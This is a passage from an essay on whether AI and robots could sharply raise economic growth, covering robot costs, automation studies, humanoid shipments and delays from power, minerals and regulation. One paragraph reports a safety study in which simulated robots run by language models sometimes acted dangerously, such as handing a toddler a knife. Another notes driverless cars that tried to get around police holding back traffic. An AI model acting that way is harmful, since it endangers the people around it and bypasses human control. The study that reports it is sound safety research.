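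Economists call a similar pattern Baumol's cost disease. When farms become more productive, wages rise across the economy because every employer has to compete for workers. A school must pay its teachers more even if they teach the same number of children. Teaching becomes more expensive relative to food, so unless people buy much less of it, it takes up a larger share of their spending.

The production route to a takeoff needs the opposite to happen. If machines are to raise growth for long, people and firms must keep spending a large part of their income on the things that machines produce. Farming clearly fails this test, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for other industries between 1947 and 1987 are more mixed:

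| Industry | Output growth per year | Price growth per year | Share of GDP in 1947 | Share of GDP in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 2.6% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Utilities | 5.4% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Information | 5.3% | 3.4% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Construction | 2.2% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Education, health care and social assistance | 4.9% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 6.0% |
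| Whole economy | 3.6% | 4.0% | 100% | 100% |

Construction, which is largely physical work, is a good example of the cost disease. Its prices rose faster than any other industry's in the official tables, and its share of GDP grew even though its output fell relative to the rest of the economy.

Utilities and information, which includes publishing and telephones, are harder to fit into the theory. Their prices rose more slowly than average, yet their shares of GDP went up because people found so many uses for electricity and phone calls. So a falling relative price does not always shrink an industry's share of GDP. But these prices fell by less than one percentage point a year relative to others, while farm prices fell by about three. If AI makes cognitive work almost free, its relative price would fall far more than either.

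Falls that large have happened. Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, cites William Nordhaus's finding that an hour of good reading light took about three hours of work to pay for in the mid-19th century and less than half a second by the late 20th. People now use far more light, but no one spends much of their income on it. Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way. But computers have kept most of their share of income since 2000 because people kept finding new uses for them. AI seems more likely to resemble computers than food, since demand for software, medical advice or entertainment has no obvious limit.

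Imas thinks people would spend much of their extra income on what he calls relational goods, which people value partly because a person provides them. He gives the example of Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. In an experiment he describes in which people bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent but raised the value of an AI-generated print by only 21 percent.

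American spending patterns fit this view. In 2022 the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But people may pay for restaurant meals mainly because they like the food or don't want to cook. The experiment shows that some buyers value a human maker, but we can't infer from it whether such goods would make up a tenth of a rich economy or most of it. If they made up most of it, fast progress elsewhere would add little to measured growth, even with robots that could do every other physical task.

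### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The conditions that Moll and Imas think are unlikely to hold all at once are these:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

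Moll and Imas add that GDP may not capture everything people gain from AI. Their spending condition covers obstacles such as messy jobs that AI can't do, relational goods and scarce physical inputs.

A long list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If the five conditions were independent and each had a 60 percent chance, all of them would hold only 8 percent of the time. But they aren't independent, because AI that could quickly automate most work could probably automate most research too, and firms would invest more if they saw it happening. The chance that all five hold could therefore be much closer to the chance of the least likely one.

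Some of the conditions look less demanding than others. US GDP was about $28 trillion in 2023, so cyberattacks would have to destroy about $280 billion of output to lower growth by one percentage point in a year. For growth to stay lower, the damage would have to rise every year as a share of GDP. Explosive research may not be necessary if Trammell and Korinek are right that automating production would be enough.

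A more serious question is who would buy the output. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that automation on this scale would raise the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market would shrink relative to the economy, which could leave AI developers with too little return on their innovations. But that market could still grow in absolute terms. If output doubled while consumption's share fell from 80 to 50 percent, consumers would buy 25 percent more than before. The danger is probably greatest early on, when firms have to invest heavily and output hasn't yet grown much.

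Farm history is most relevant to how fast automation happens and what people spend money on. One reply to Moll and Imas is that tractors changed one industry, while AI could change most industries at once. Raising national growth from 2 percent to 10 percent in 1950 would have required farm productivity to grow by about 120 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for about a third of today's GDP. If so, AI would need to increase cognitive work by about 24 percent a year to raise growth by the same amount.

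That pace looks achievable, but the effect on growth would last only if cognitive work kept its share of spending. After five years, the amount of cognitive work would have almost tripled. If the amount of other work stayed constant and the elasticity between the two were 0.3, the weak-link formula implies that cognitive work's share of spending would fall from a third to about 4 percent. At an elasticity of 0.75, the share would still be about 26 percent and growth would still be fast. So the initial size of AI's market matters less than whether AI can also take over the tasks that spending shifts to.

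Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* simulates an economy with AI. In the simulation, growth may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, while growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of them. If AI automated tasks at the pace of farm automation, 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year, it would take about 18 years to automate 30 percent and 35 to 60 years to automate 50 to 70 percent.

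But how fast machines take over tasks must matter as much as how many they take over. Jones and Tonetti estimate that between 1950 and 2023, machines took over about 70 percent of the tasks that people in US business were doing in 1950, yet growth never rose sharply. Workers had decades to move into other jobs, and spending shifted with them over the same period. If AI took over 30 percent of tasks in five years, it would be taking over about 7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, more than three times the farm rate.

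Unlike tractors, AI could also do research, and the farm accounts suggest this might matter even where robots make little progress. Up to 1.5 of the 3.3 percentage points of yearly productivity growth came from sources other than the machines' lead, or up to 2.9 points if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. If much of this growth came from better seeds, livestock and growing methods, then research made physical work more productive without replacing the workers. AI might do the same for construction by designing materials that take less labor to install, though builders would still have to learn to use them and inspectors would have to approve them.

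## How much physical work can robots do now, and at what cost?

The most detailed estimate of what robots can do comes from Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (September 30, 2026). Anthropic finds that robots can perform about three quarters of the physical tasks that Americans do at work, but cost less than people for only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Both sides of the growth debate can find support in these figures.

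The study covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, weighted by working time. The Korean reporter 최 (2026) writes in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that physical tasks take up 46 percent of that time. Robots can do 74 percent of this physical work, or 34 percent of all work by time. Anthropic defines a robot as an autonomous machine that senses and acts, so a driverless car counts but a tractor with a driver does not.

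Anthropic's language model Claude did much of the rating. It analyzed the jobs, estimated how long each task takes, and judged what robots can do and what they would cost. Sometimes it inferred a robot's ability from examples of similar work. 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese article on the study, notes that the figures are therefore estimates, not workplace measurements.

The ratings distinguish three kinds of workplace: places built for robots, such as an assembly line; fairly orderly places that people also use, such as a warehouse; and unpredictable places, such as a street. About two thirds of the work that robots can do belongs to the first kind, according to Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, an investor's newsletter. That gives the following rough split:

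| | Share of physical work | Share of all working time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can do it, but only in places built for them | 49% | 23% |
| Robots can do it in less controlled places | 25% | 11% |
| Robots cannot do it yet | 26% | 12% |

Robots can do at most about a quarter of physical work in workplaces that haven't been rebuilt. Automating another half depends on redesigning the tasks, which took tomato growers about ten years of research and orchard owners much longer. Driving and warehouse jobs score high in the study, while nursing and general repair score low even in highly controlled settings, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

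Robots and language models together can do about 80 percent of job tasks, measured by working time. The rest are either highly interpersonal or require physical skills that robots lack. If there is a lasting bottleneck, it will most likely be in these tasks.

Anthropic also estimates that each year, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that rate, they would take about 34 years to become able to do half of the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over the remaining farm tasks at the same rate, but they counted what machines actually did, while Anthropic counts what robots could do. Both estimates rely on a language model's judgments.

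If the 2 percent figure held for the past 50 years, robots in the mid-1970s could already do almost 30 percent of today's physical work, even though factories had very few robots then. Either progress has sped up since then or the measure counts what quite simple machines can do.

Workers in the jobs that robots can do are more often men, have less education and earn less than other workers. Their low pay makes it harder for robots to cost less than they do. It also fits poorly with Jones and Tonetti's assumption that machines tend to take over tasks where labor is expensive, although firms may not have automated the tasks that robots can do.

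### Why a robot that can weld costs more than a welder

To compare costs, Claude estimated how much a company would spend per year on robots that do as much work as one person. The estimate includes buying and installing the robots, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. It assumes that wages and jobs stay as they are.

Welding shows why the result can be so high. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work. 中村 notes that each of these tasks needs additional equipment. Automating the whole job would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to 최. Packing is much easier to automate because robots can do 97 percent of its tasks, and it is among the jobs where they can already compete on cost.

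If an employer automates only the welding and keeps a person for everything else, the robot saves only the hours the employer stops paying for, just as the Fordson saved corn farmers only a horse or two.

The 0.3 percent is also low because firms have already bought many of the robots that were worth buying. Factories worldwide had 5 million robots at work in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before (The Robot Report, *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide*, 2026). They installed more than 600,000 new robots that year. When a robot welds a car body, nobody spends working time on that weld, so a study of what people do at work will mostly miss it.

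If firms buy robots soon after they become cheaper than workers, workers will always be cheaper for most of the tasks they still do. The share of those tasks that robots could do more cheaply could therefore stay near zero while robots steadily took over work. This share mainly measures how much profitable automation firms have not yet carried out. To learn how fast robots could spread, we need to know how fast their costs will fall.

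### How firm are the 40 years?

Robot costs would have to fall by about 70 percent for robots to be cheaper than people for a tenth of American work, Palihapitiya reports. If costs fall by the same percentage every year, the wait is:

years = ln(0.30) ÷ ln(1 − yearly fall in costs)

At the past rate of about 3 percent a year, this gives 39.5 years, which matches Anthropic's figure. The table shows how much the answer depends on that rate. Its middle column uses another estimate that 최 reports, in which a 20 percent fall in robot prices would raise the share to only 0.8 percent.

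| Yearly fall in robot costs | Years until robots are cheaper for 0.8% of work | Years until robots are cheaper for 10% of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 15 | 80 |
| 3% (past trend) | 7 | 40 |
| 5% | 4 | 23 |
| 8% | 3 | 14 |
| 12% | 2 | 9 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 |

In Anthropic's fastest scenario, rapid advances in robotics make costs fall up to four times as fast as before, and the share reaches 10 percent around 2040. This implies that costs fall by an average of about 8 percent a year.

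Anthropic measures cost per unit of work, so costs can fall even if the price of a robot does not. A robot that works twice as fast for the same money costs half as much per task. If robot prices fell 3 percent a year, the same saving would take 23 years. Better software could bring such improvements fairly suddenly, and past robot prices are of little use in predicting when.

Today's robot costs are uncertain too. If Claude's estimate is twice the true figure, costs would have to fall by only 40 percent, which would take 17 years at the past rate. An error that large is quite possible, since published estimates of a robot's hourly cost differ by much more than a factor of two.

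The wait also depends on wages, which AI could raise or lower. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay outside cognitive occupations rises by about a third, which would shorten the wait from 40 years to about 30. If displaced office workers crowded into physical jobs and pay there fell by 63 percent, as in the worst case calculated earlier, the wait would grow to 72 years.

The threshold of 10 percent of all work is also not very high. It is a little over a fifth of physical work, so people would still be cheaper for most of the rest. Even where robots were cheaper, some firms would keep people because of customers' preferences and regulation, which Anthropic lists as further barriers. The estimate is therefore of when automation would reach an early stage, and the physical bottleneck would end later.

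### What does an hour of robot work cost?

Estimates of a robot's hourly cost range from $2 to more than $35 (Minevich 2026, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*). The $2 figure, from the consulting firm Roland Berger, covers energy, software, network access and scheduled maintenance, but leaves out the cost of the robot itself. The bank JPMorgan puts the cost at $10 to $12. The figures above $35 come from reports on early industrial use.

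Estimates of a robot's hourly cost usually differ most in how many hours they assume it works. Minevich gives the example of a $90,000 robot that lasts five years. If it works 2,000 hours a year, about the same as a full-time employee, the machine costs $9 an hour, and maintenance and other expenses might bring the total to $12. If it works only 1,000 hours a year, the machine alone costs $18 an hour.

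Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid robot called Digit, published its own cost model in a filing for investors. It expects its next robot to cost roughly $400,000 over five years, or $80,000 a year, and compares this with a worker who costs $30 an hour:

$80,000 ÷ $30 per hour = about 2,700 hours a year

Agility's robot costs $40 an hour if it works one shift a day, which is more than a worker costs, and $20 an hour if it works two, which is less. But this comparison assumes that the robot does as much work in an hour as a person. JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If that were true of Agility's robot, it would have to work more than 5,300 hours a year, or almost 15 hours every day, to break even.

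Agility's robots have so far worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about what 33 full-time employees work in a year. In 2025 the company had sales of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140.2 million. Losses of this size are common in young companies, but they mean that the cost model has not yet been proven in practice.

Machines built for one job have done much better commercially. Palihapitiya reports that Intuitive's surgical robots brought in about $10 billion last year, and Symbotic's warehouse systems about $2.8 billion through September. A surgeon controls Intuitive's robots throughout the operation, so they help a highly paid worker rather than replace one. Their commercial success therefore does not contradict Erdil's expectation that surgery would be among the last jobs machines take over.

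### The best robots of 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. Google DeepMind tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in sorted containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time.

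This is impressive for a general-purpose robot in a real factory. But according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line moved. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out what the robot's work cost.

A success rate of 96 percent may also be too low for a production line. If that rate is per pick and the robot makes one pick every 20 seconds, it fails about 58 times in an eight-hour shift. A person could stand by to correct the mistakes, as people do with Ambi's package sorters, but that person's pay would be part of the robot's cost. Sorting brackets is fairly structured work, because the parts are rigid and somebody has already put them in bins.

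The same model does worse at some household tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three results from Google DeepMind's tests:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

A robot that misses the dustpan half the time is too unreliable to work as a cleaner. But the earlier model could not do the task at all, so the speed of improvement may matter more than the current success rate. Google DeepMind chose the tasks, and its examples probably show the largest gains. Across more than 200 tasks, success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than the earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

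Longer jobs require much higher reliability at each step. If a robot succeeds at each step 96 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a ten-step job only 66 percent of the time. To complete the job 96 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.6 percent of the time. A robot that notices a failed step and tries again doesn't need each attempt to be as reliable, so recovering from mistakes may be as valuable as avoiding them.

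Homes are a harder test than factories because each one is different. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, tested its robot in 30 homes that were new to the robot. Palihapitiya reports that, according to Figure, adding video of people to the training data raised the share of tasks the robot fully finished from 9 to 56 percent. Figure has a commercial interest in this result, but if the result is right, video of people can already make up for some of the missing robot data, something Goldberg doubted in 2025.

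General-purpose language models can now control robots too, although nobody built them for that. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A simulation can test whether a model understands a task and plans sensible movements, but it is a weaker test of handling real objects.

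Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, cite two studies in which Astra beat the best specialized robot models at handling objects. In their own experiments, they put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

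Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so a household robot would make such mistakes far less often. The comparison still matters for forecasts because it suggests that good performance on written tests is weak evidence of how safely a model would act in a kitchen. The researchers also collect old predictions about household robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

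AI also helps with the engineering work that robots need. In August 2025, teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to make a robot dog perform various tasks. Anthropic's best model at the time, working alone, got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team at every task the teams had completed.

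Ilie and colleagues say this is far from solving robotics. The robot dog did not run or grip any better than before. But someone has to connect and program every robot a firm installs, which is part of why early robots cost so much more than their purchase price. If AI can do most of that work, small factories and rarely repeated jobs might become worth automating.

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence of robots working in places not built for them. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own, but no other robot has a comparable record in public places.

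Waymo's cars still have trouble with rare situations. On November 11, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. So even a robot with a very good average record can lose access to part of its market because of a few unusual mistakes.

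Driving is also easier than most physical work in one way, because a car has to avoid touching things, while a plumber or fruit picker has to touch them with the right amount of force. Waymo's success shows that machines can see and decide well enough to work among people, but it is much weaker evidence that they can handle objects.

### Robots on farms

On farms, too, robots have advanced furthest in jobs that need little handling. Satellite guidance steers a tractor while the driver sits in the cab. Farmers used it on about 5 percent of American corn acres in 2001 and 58 percent in 2016, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Guidance improves the driver's work and makes longer days easier, but it saves little labor as long as someone has to stay in the cab.

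Spraying is at an earlier stage. The tractor maker Deere sells a sprayer that uses cameras to find weeds and sprays only those. Deere says farmers used it on more than a million acres in 2024 and needed 59 percent less herbicide on average. That acreage is well under 1 percent of American cropland, and most of the saving is in chemicals. A machine that weeds vegetable fields could save more labor, because people still do much of that work with hoes.

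Of the farm jobs that need careful contact, milking is the main one that robots already do commercially. For a robot, milking has two advantages over picking fruit. The cow walks to the robot and stands in a stall, so the robot works in a place built for it. Cows also need milking every day of the year, so the robot is rarely idle.

The table illustrates the second advantage by comparing different jobs for the $90,000 robot that lasts five years. The hours are assumptions, and the cost covers only the machine.

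| Job | Hours of work a year | Cost of the machine per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Milking, 20 hours every day | 7,300 | $2.50 |
| Warehouse work, one shift | 2,000 | $9 |
| Picking strawberries for six months, 40 hours a week | 1,000 | $18 |
| Picking apples for eight weeks, 50 hours a week | 400 | $45 |
| Picking apples for eight weeks, 20 hours every day | 1,100 | $16 |

An apple-picking robot that works only during the day therefore costs 18 times as much per hour as the same machine in a milking stall. It would have to pick as fast as several people to be worth buying. Working at night would remove much of this disadvantage, if the robot's cameras can work in artificial light. A robot that could pick apples in the fall and prune the trees in winter would reduce the disadvantage further, but it would have to do two difficult jobs well.

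Short seasons also make it hard to build a business around such machines, because a company whose machine almost works has to keep paying its engineers until the next harvest. Abundant Robotics, a California company, developed a harvester that sucked apples off the tree through a tube. The harvester picked fruit commercially in New Zealand in 2019, but the company closed in 2021. Small Robot Company, a British maker of weeding robots, closed in 2024.

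People still pick most strawberries and cut most head lettuce by hand. Apple picking is probably closer to automation, because many growers are replanting their orchards in a form that suits robots.

Damage limits how much a picking robot may cost. At the earlier figures for hand picking and damaged fruit, the most a blueberry grower should pay for robot picking, per pound, is roughly:

50 cents − (share of berries damaged × 100 cents)

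To save a grower money, a robot that damages 4 percent of the berries has to pick for less than 46 cents a pound, and one that damages 20 percent has to pick for less than 30 cents. If the robot picks for 45 cents, reducing the damage from 4 percent to zero would raise the grower's saving from 1 cent a pound to 5. Doubling its speed instead, with damage still at 4 percent, would cut the cost to about 23 cents and raise the saving to about 23. Once a robot is reasonably gentle, growers gain more from making it faster than from eliminating the remaining damage, whereas a car factory tends to need precision more than speed.

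## Could AI remove the physical bottleneck faster than farmers did?

If robot costs keep falling at their past rate, robots will take about 40 years to become cheaper than people for a tenth of American work. But that trend comes from a period when people designed the robots, built them and programmed them for each job. The change could be much faster because AI could soon do most of the designing and programming, and robots could later do the building.

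### From directing people to building robots

Davidson and Hadshar describe how this might happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. At first, AI directs people who do the physical work. Robots then take over more and more of it, until they can run whole factories and build more robots without human help. Davidson and Hadshar also imagine a later, far more speculative stage in which microscopic machines do the building.

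AI could direct people in physical work without any progress in robotics. A worker could wear a phone that let AI see and hear the work and explain each step. Displaced office workers might then be able to do some plumbing or electrical work without years of training.

Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. Office workers who switched to physical jobs could double the physical workforce. Multiplied together, these factors give a 9- to 12-fold increase.

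The threefold gain from better firms is hard to believe, because the best firms may also have better staff, equipment and locations. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses much lower figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average factory, and Binder thinks AI could close about a third of such gaps, which would raise output by about 17 percent. Replacing the threefold gain with this figure lowers the total gain to between 3.5 and 4.7 times.

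Even a 3.5-fold gain, spread over ten years, would raise physical output by 13 percent a year. AI-directed labor might therefore start a takeoff before robots could do much. But nobody has tested it on anything like this scale, and the estimate assumes that millions of office workers would take physical jobs and learn them quickly. They would also need tools, materials and, in some trades, a license.

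### How quickly could machines copy themselves?

People can only work so efficiently, so growth would eventually depend on robots building robots. Suppose a robot, together with its share of the factory, mine and power plant behind it, can reproduce its own value in T years, and the copy starts work once it is complete. The stock of robots and supporting equipment then doubles every T years:

growth rate = ln(2) ÷ T

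| Time to make a copy (T) | Growth rate, ln(2) ÷ T | Increase per year | Stock after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 100% | 1,024 times |
| 3 years | 0.23 | 26% | 10 times |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 7% | 2 times |

T is short if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce, run for many hours a day and wear out slowly. It also depends on how much of their output goes into new machines and how long those take to build. Forethought notes that American manufacturers' output in 2022 was worth about half the capital they used. If all that output went into new capital, T would be about two years, before allowing for wear.

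T has to include steelworks, chip factories and power plants, because a robot can't make another robot without them. A robot on its own looks much faster. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does this with input-output tables, which the US government compiles to show what each industry buys from the others. Binder takes the 2017 tables for 398 industries and adds data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers, but that every industry otherwise keeps its current methods, and then finds the mix of industries that would grow fastest if the economy reinvested everything it produced. In that mix, construction rises from about 5 to 20 percent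 of output and machinery from 1 to 17 percent.

The resulting economy doubles in size about once a year. The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more obstacles while keeping the earlier ones.

| Added to the calculation | Doubling time if factories run as they do today | Doubling time if they run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (labor is free) | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
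| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delivery and construction times | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

These rates are far above the 3 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti's investment figures implied for an economy run entirely by machines. Much of the difference arises because that economy invested only 20 percent of its output. The same formula gives 35 percent growth if it invests everything. Most of the remaining difference is presumably because the higher rates leave out things like housing, which use capital without helping to build machines.

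Higher robot costs slow growth less than one might expect. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. With today's humanoids it would probably be even longer, but companies don't yet make them on anything like the scale of cars.

An actual economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too few machine tools and too little metal. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand. If the economy saves half its output and new equipment takes six months to start working, utilities take 4.3 years to double (about 17 percent growth a year) and another 2.3 years to double again (about 35 percent a year).

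Binder does not try to convert these increases in physical output into GDP. Farm output became much cheaper as it grew, so it added less and less to national growth. The calculation starts on the day that machines can do every job in production, including repairing an old pump in a mine, and does not estimate when that day will come.

### What farm machinery lacked

Binder argues that robots will follow soon after AI can do all cognitive work, because they mainly lack a good controller. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have used similar machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, an equally capable AI could too.

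The same AI could then control a robotic arm, an excavator and a truck. Farm inventors could not reuse their work this way, since a device for gripping cotton was no use for milking cows. Companies also could not copy skills from one farm machine to another, and the machines could not help design their successors.

Binder's argument is partly true by definition. A person can operate a robot remotely with a computer, so an AI that could do every cognitive task could do that too. But AI could learn to do nearly all other cognitive work before it can operate robots well, and in 2026 it is much better at proving theorems than at housework. So of the three advantages over farm machinery, companies can already copy skills and get some help with design, but they don't yet have a controller that works well in most machines.

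### When coal replaced land

The Industrial Revolution is a more encouraging precedent for a takeoff than the tractor. Before it, land limited what Britain could produce, because food for workers and horses and wood for much of the heat all had to be grown. When the population grew, there was less land per person and wages fell.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) studied centuries of data on English wages, population, land rents and capital. They found that much of the faster growth during the Industrial Revolution came from production depending less on land, rather than from productivity growing faster. Coal mines need little land, and steam engines turned coal into power for mills, pumps and eventually railways.

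Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 percent. In medieval times that would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but this time wages stagnated. They rose more in the next 60 years than in the previous 200. Land rents stayed fairly flat, although they should have risen sharply if land had remained as essential as before.

Tractors replaced workers in one shrinking industry, and national growth hardly changed. Growth did rise for good when coal made production across much of the economy less dependent on land, a scarce input. It might rise again if robots made production less dependent on human labor. One sign of this would be a large fall in labor's share of income, which has not happened so far in the 2020s.

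This history is better evidence for a lasting rise in growth than for a fast one. The change took several decades, and by most estimates it raised British output growth to only 2 or 2.5 percent a year. Replacing labor may also be harder than replacing land, because people do a much wider range of things.

### Which delays would remain?

Robots could build faster than people, but new machines would still have to wait for buildings, power and permits. Binder uses a simple one-product economy to show how much a wait matters:

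growth rate = growth rate without a wait × e^(−growth rate × years of waiting)

The growth rate appears on both sides because waiting costs more when the economy is growing fast. The table starts from Binder's rate of 0.79 for factories that run around the clock, and the last column doubles that rate.

| Wait before new machines start work | Growth per year | Growth per year if machines were twice as productive |
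|---|---|---|
| None | 120% | 385% |
| 1 year | 63% | 111% |
| 2 years | 45% | 71% |
| 5 years | 27% | 38% |
| 10 years | 17% | 23% |

Growth in this fully automated economy could still take off with a ten-year wait for everything, but it would not be explosive. Better machines help less as the wait gets longer, so past some point shortening the wait would help more than improving the machines.

Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half the building time. If factory construction were the only constraint, growth would therefore still exceed 60 percent a year.

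**Power.** A major transmission line in the United States often takes about ten years to complete, and most of that time goes to choosing routes, getting permits and dealing with lawsuits. Binder's fastest estimates assume that AI removes regulatory delays entirely, so they show what is physically possible. Governments and courts would decide how much of that happens. Firms could avoid some of the wait by building power plants next to their factories.

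**Minerals.** Copper is the most worrying metal. The ore that miners dig has fallen from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent copper, which would take 3.3 times as much mining equipment per ton of copper. This would slow growth only a little, because mining is a small part of the economy and aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses.

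Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5 years. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this was not nearly enough.

The time it takes to open mines may matter more than the cost of running them. A new mine commonly takes more than 15 years from discovery to production, though exploration, studies and permits take up most of that time.

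**Computer chips.** Another reader thought chip production was the most likely bottleneck, because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital needed, but acknowledged not having looked into it in detail. The whole method has a weakness here, because input-output tables can show that an economy has enough machinery in total even when it is short of one essential machine, such as the equipment for printing the most advanced chips, which only one company makes.

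**Field trials.** AI could help breeders and engineers test hundreds of designs, instead of a few, in one season. They could work in both hemispheres to get two harvests a year. But if each round of designs depends on the results of the last, five rounds would still take at least two years. Farming is less than 1 percent of American GDP, so this wait would delay farm robots much more than it would delay a takeoff in economic growth.

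**Safety approval.** Regulators can move quickly in an emergency, but their procedures still take time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of Pfizer's COVID vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on it almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Approval usually takes much longer for machines that work among people. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and California barred its cars from freeways as recently as November 2026.

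Binder expects regulation to delay robots but not stop them, because production would move to places that allowed them. Industries do move, as when Taiwan took over the export market of California's asparagus growers. But rewiring a house or caring for a patient can't be moved to another country, so local rules could delay robots in this kind of work for much longer.

**Existing equipment.** Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value each year, and buildings lose 2 to 4 percent. If firms replaced things only as they wore out, replacing half would take roughly three to seven years for equipment and 17 to 35 years for buildings. Old equipment would matter less in a fast-growing economy. If the total stock of equipment doubled in three years, the old machines would make up at most half of it.

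### How many robots do factories make now?

A takeoff driven by robots would start from a small base. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Over 60 percent went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. Only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, together about 4,000 robots.

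Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that global shipments of humanoid robots passed 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) says most of the growth came from robots serving people in parks, shops and other public places.

Another count is much higher. According to an industry report cited in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), China alone shipped over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a humanoid.

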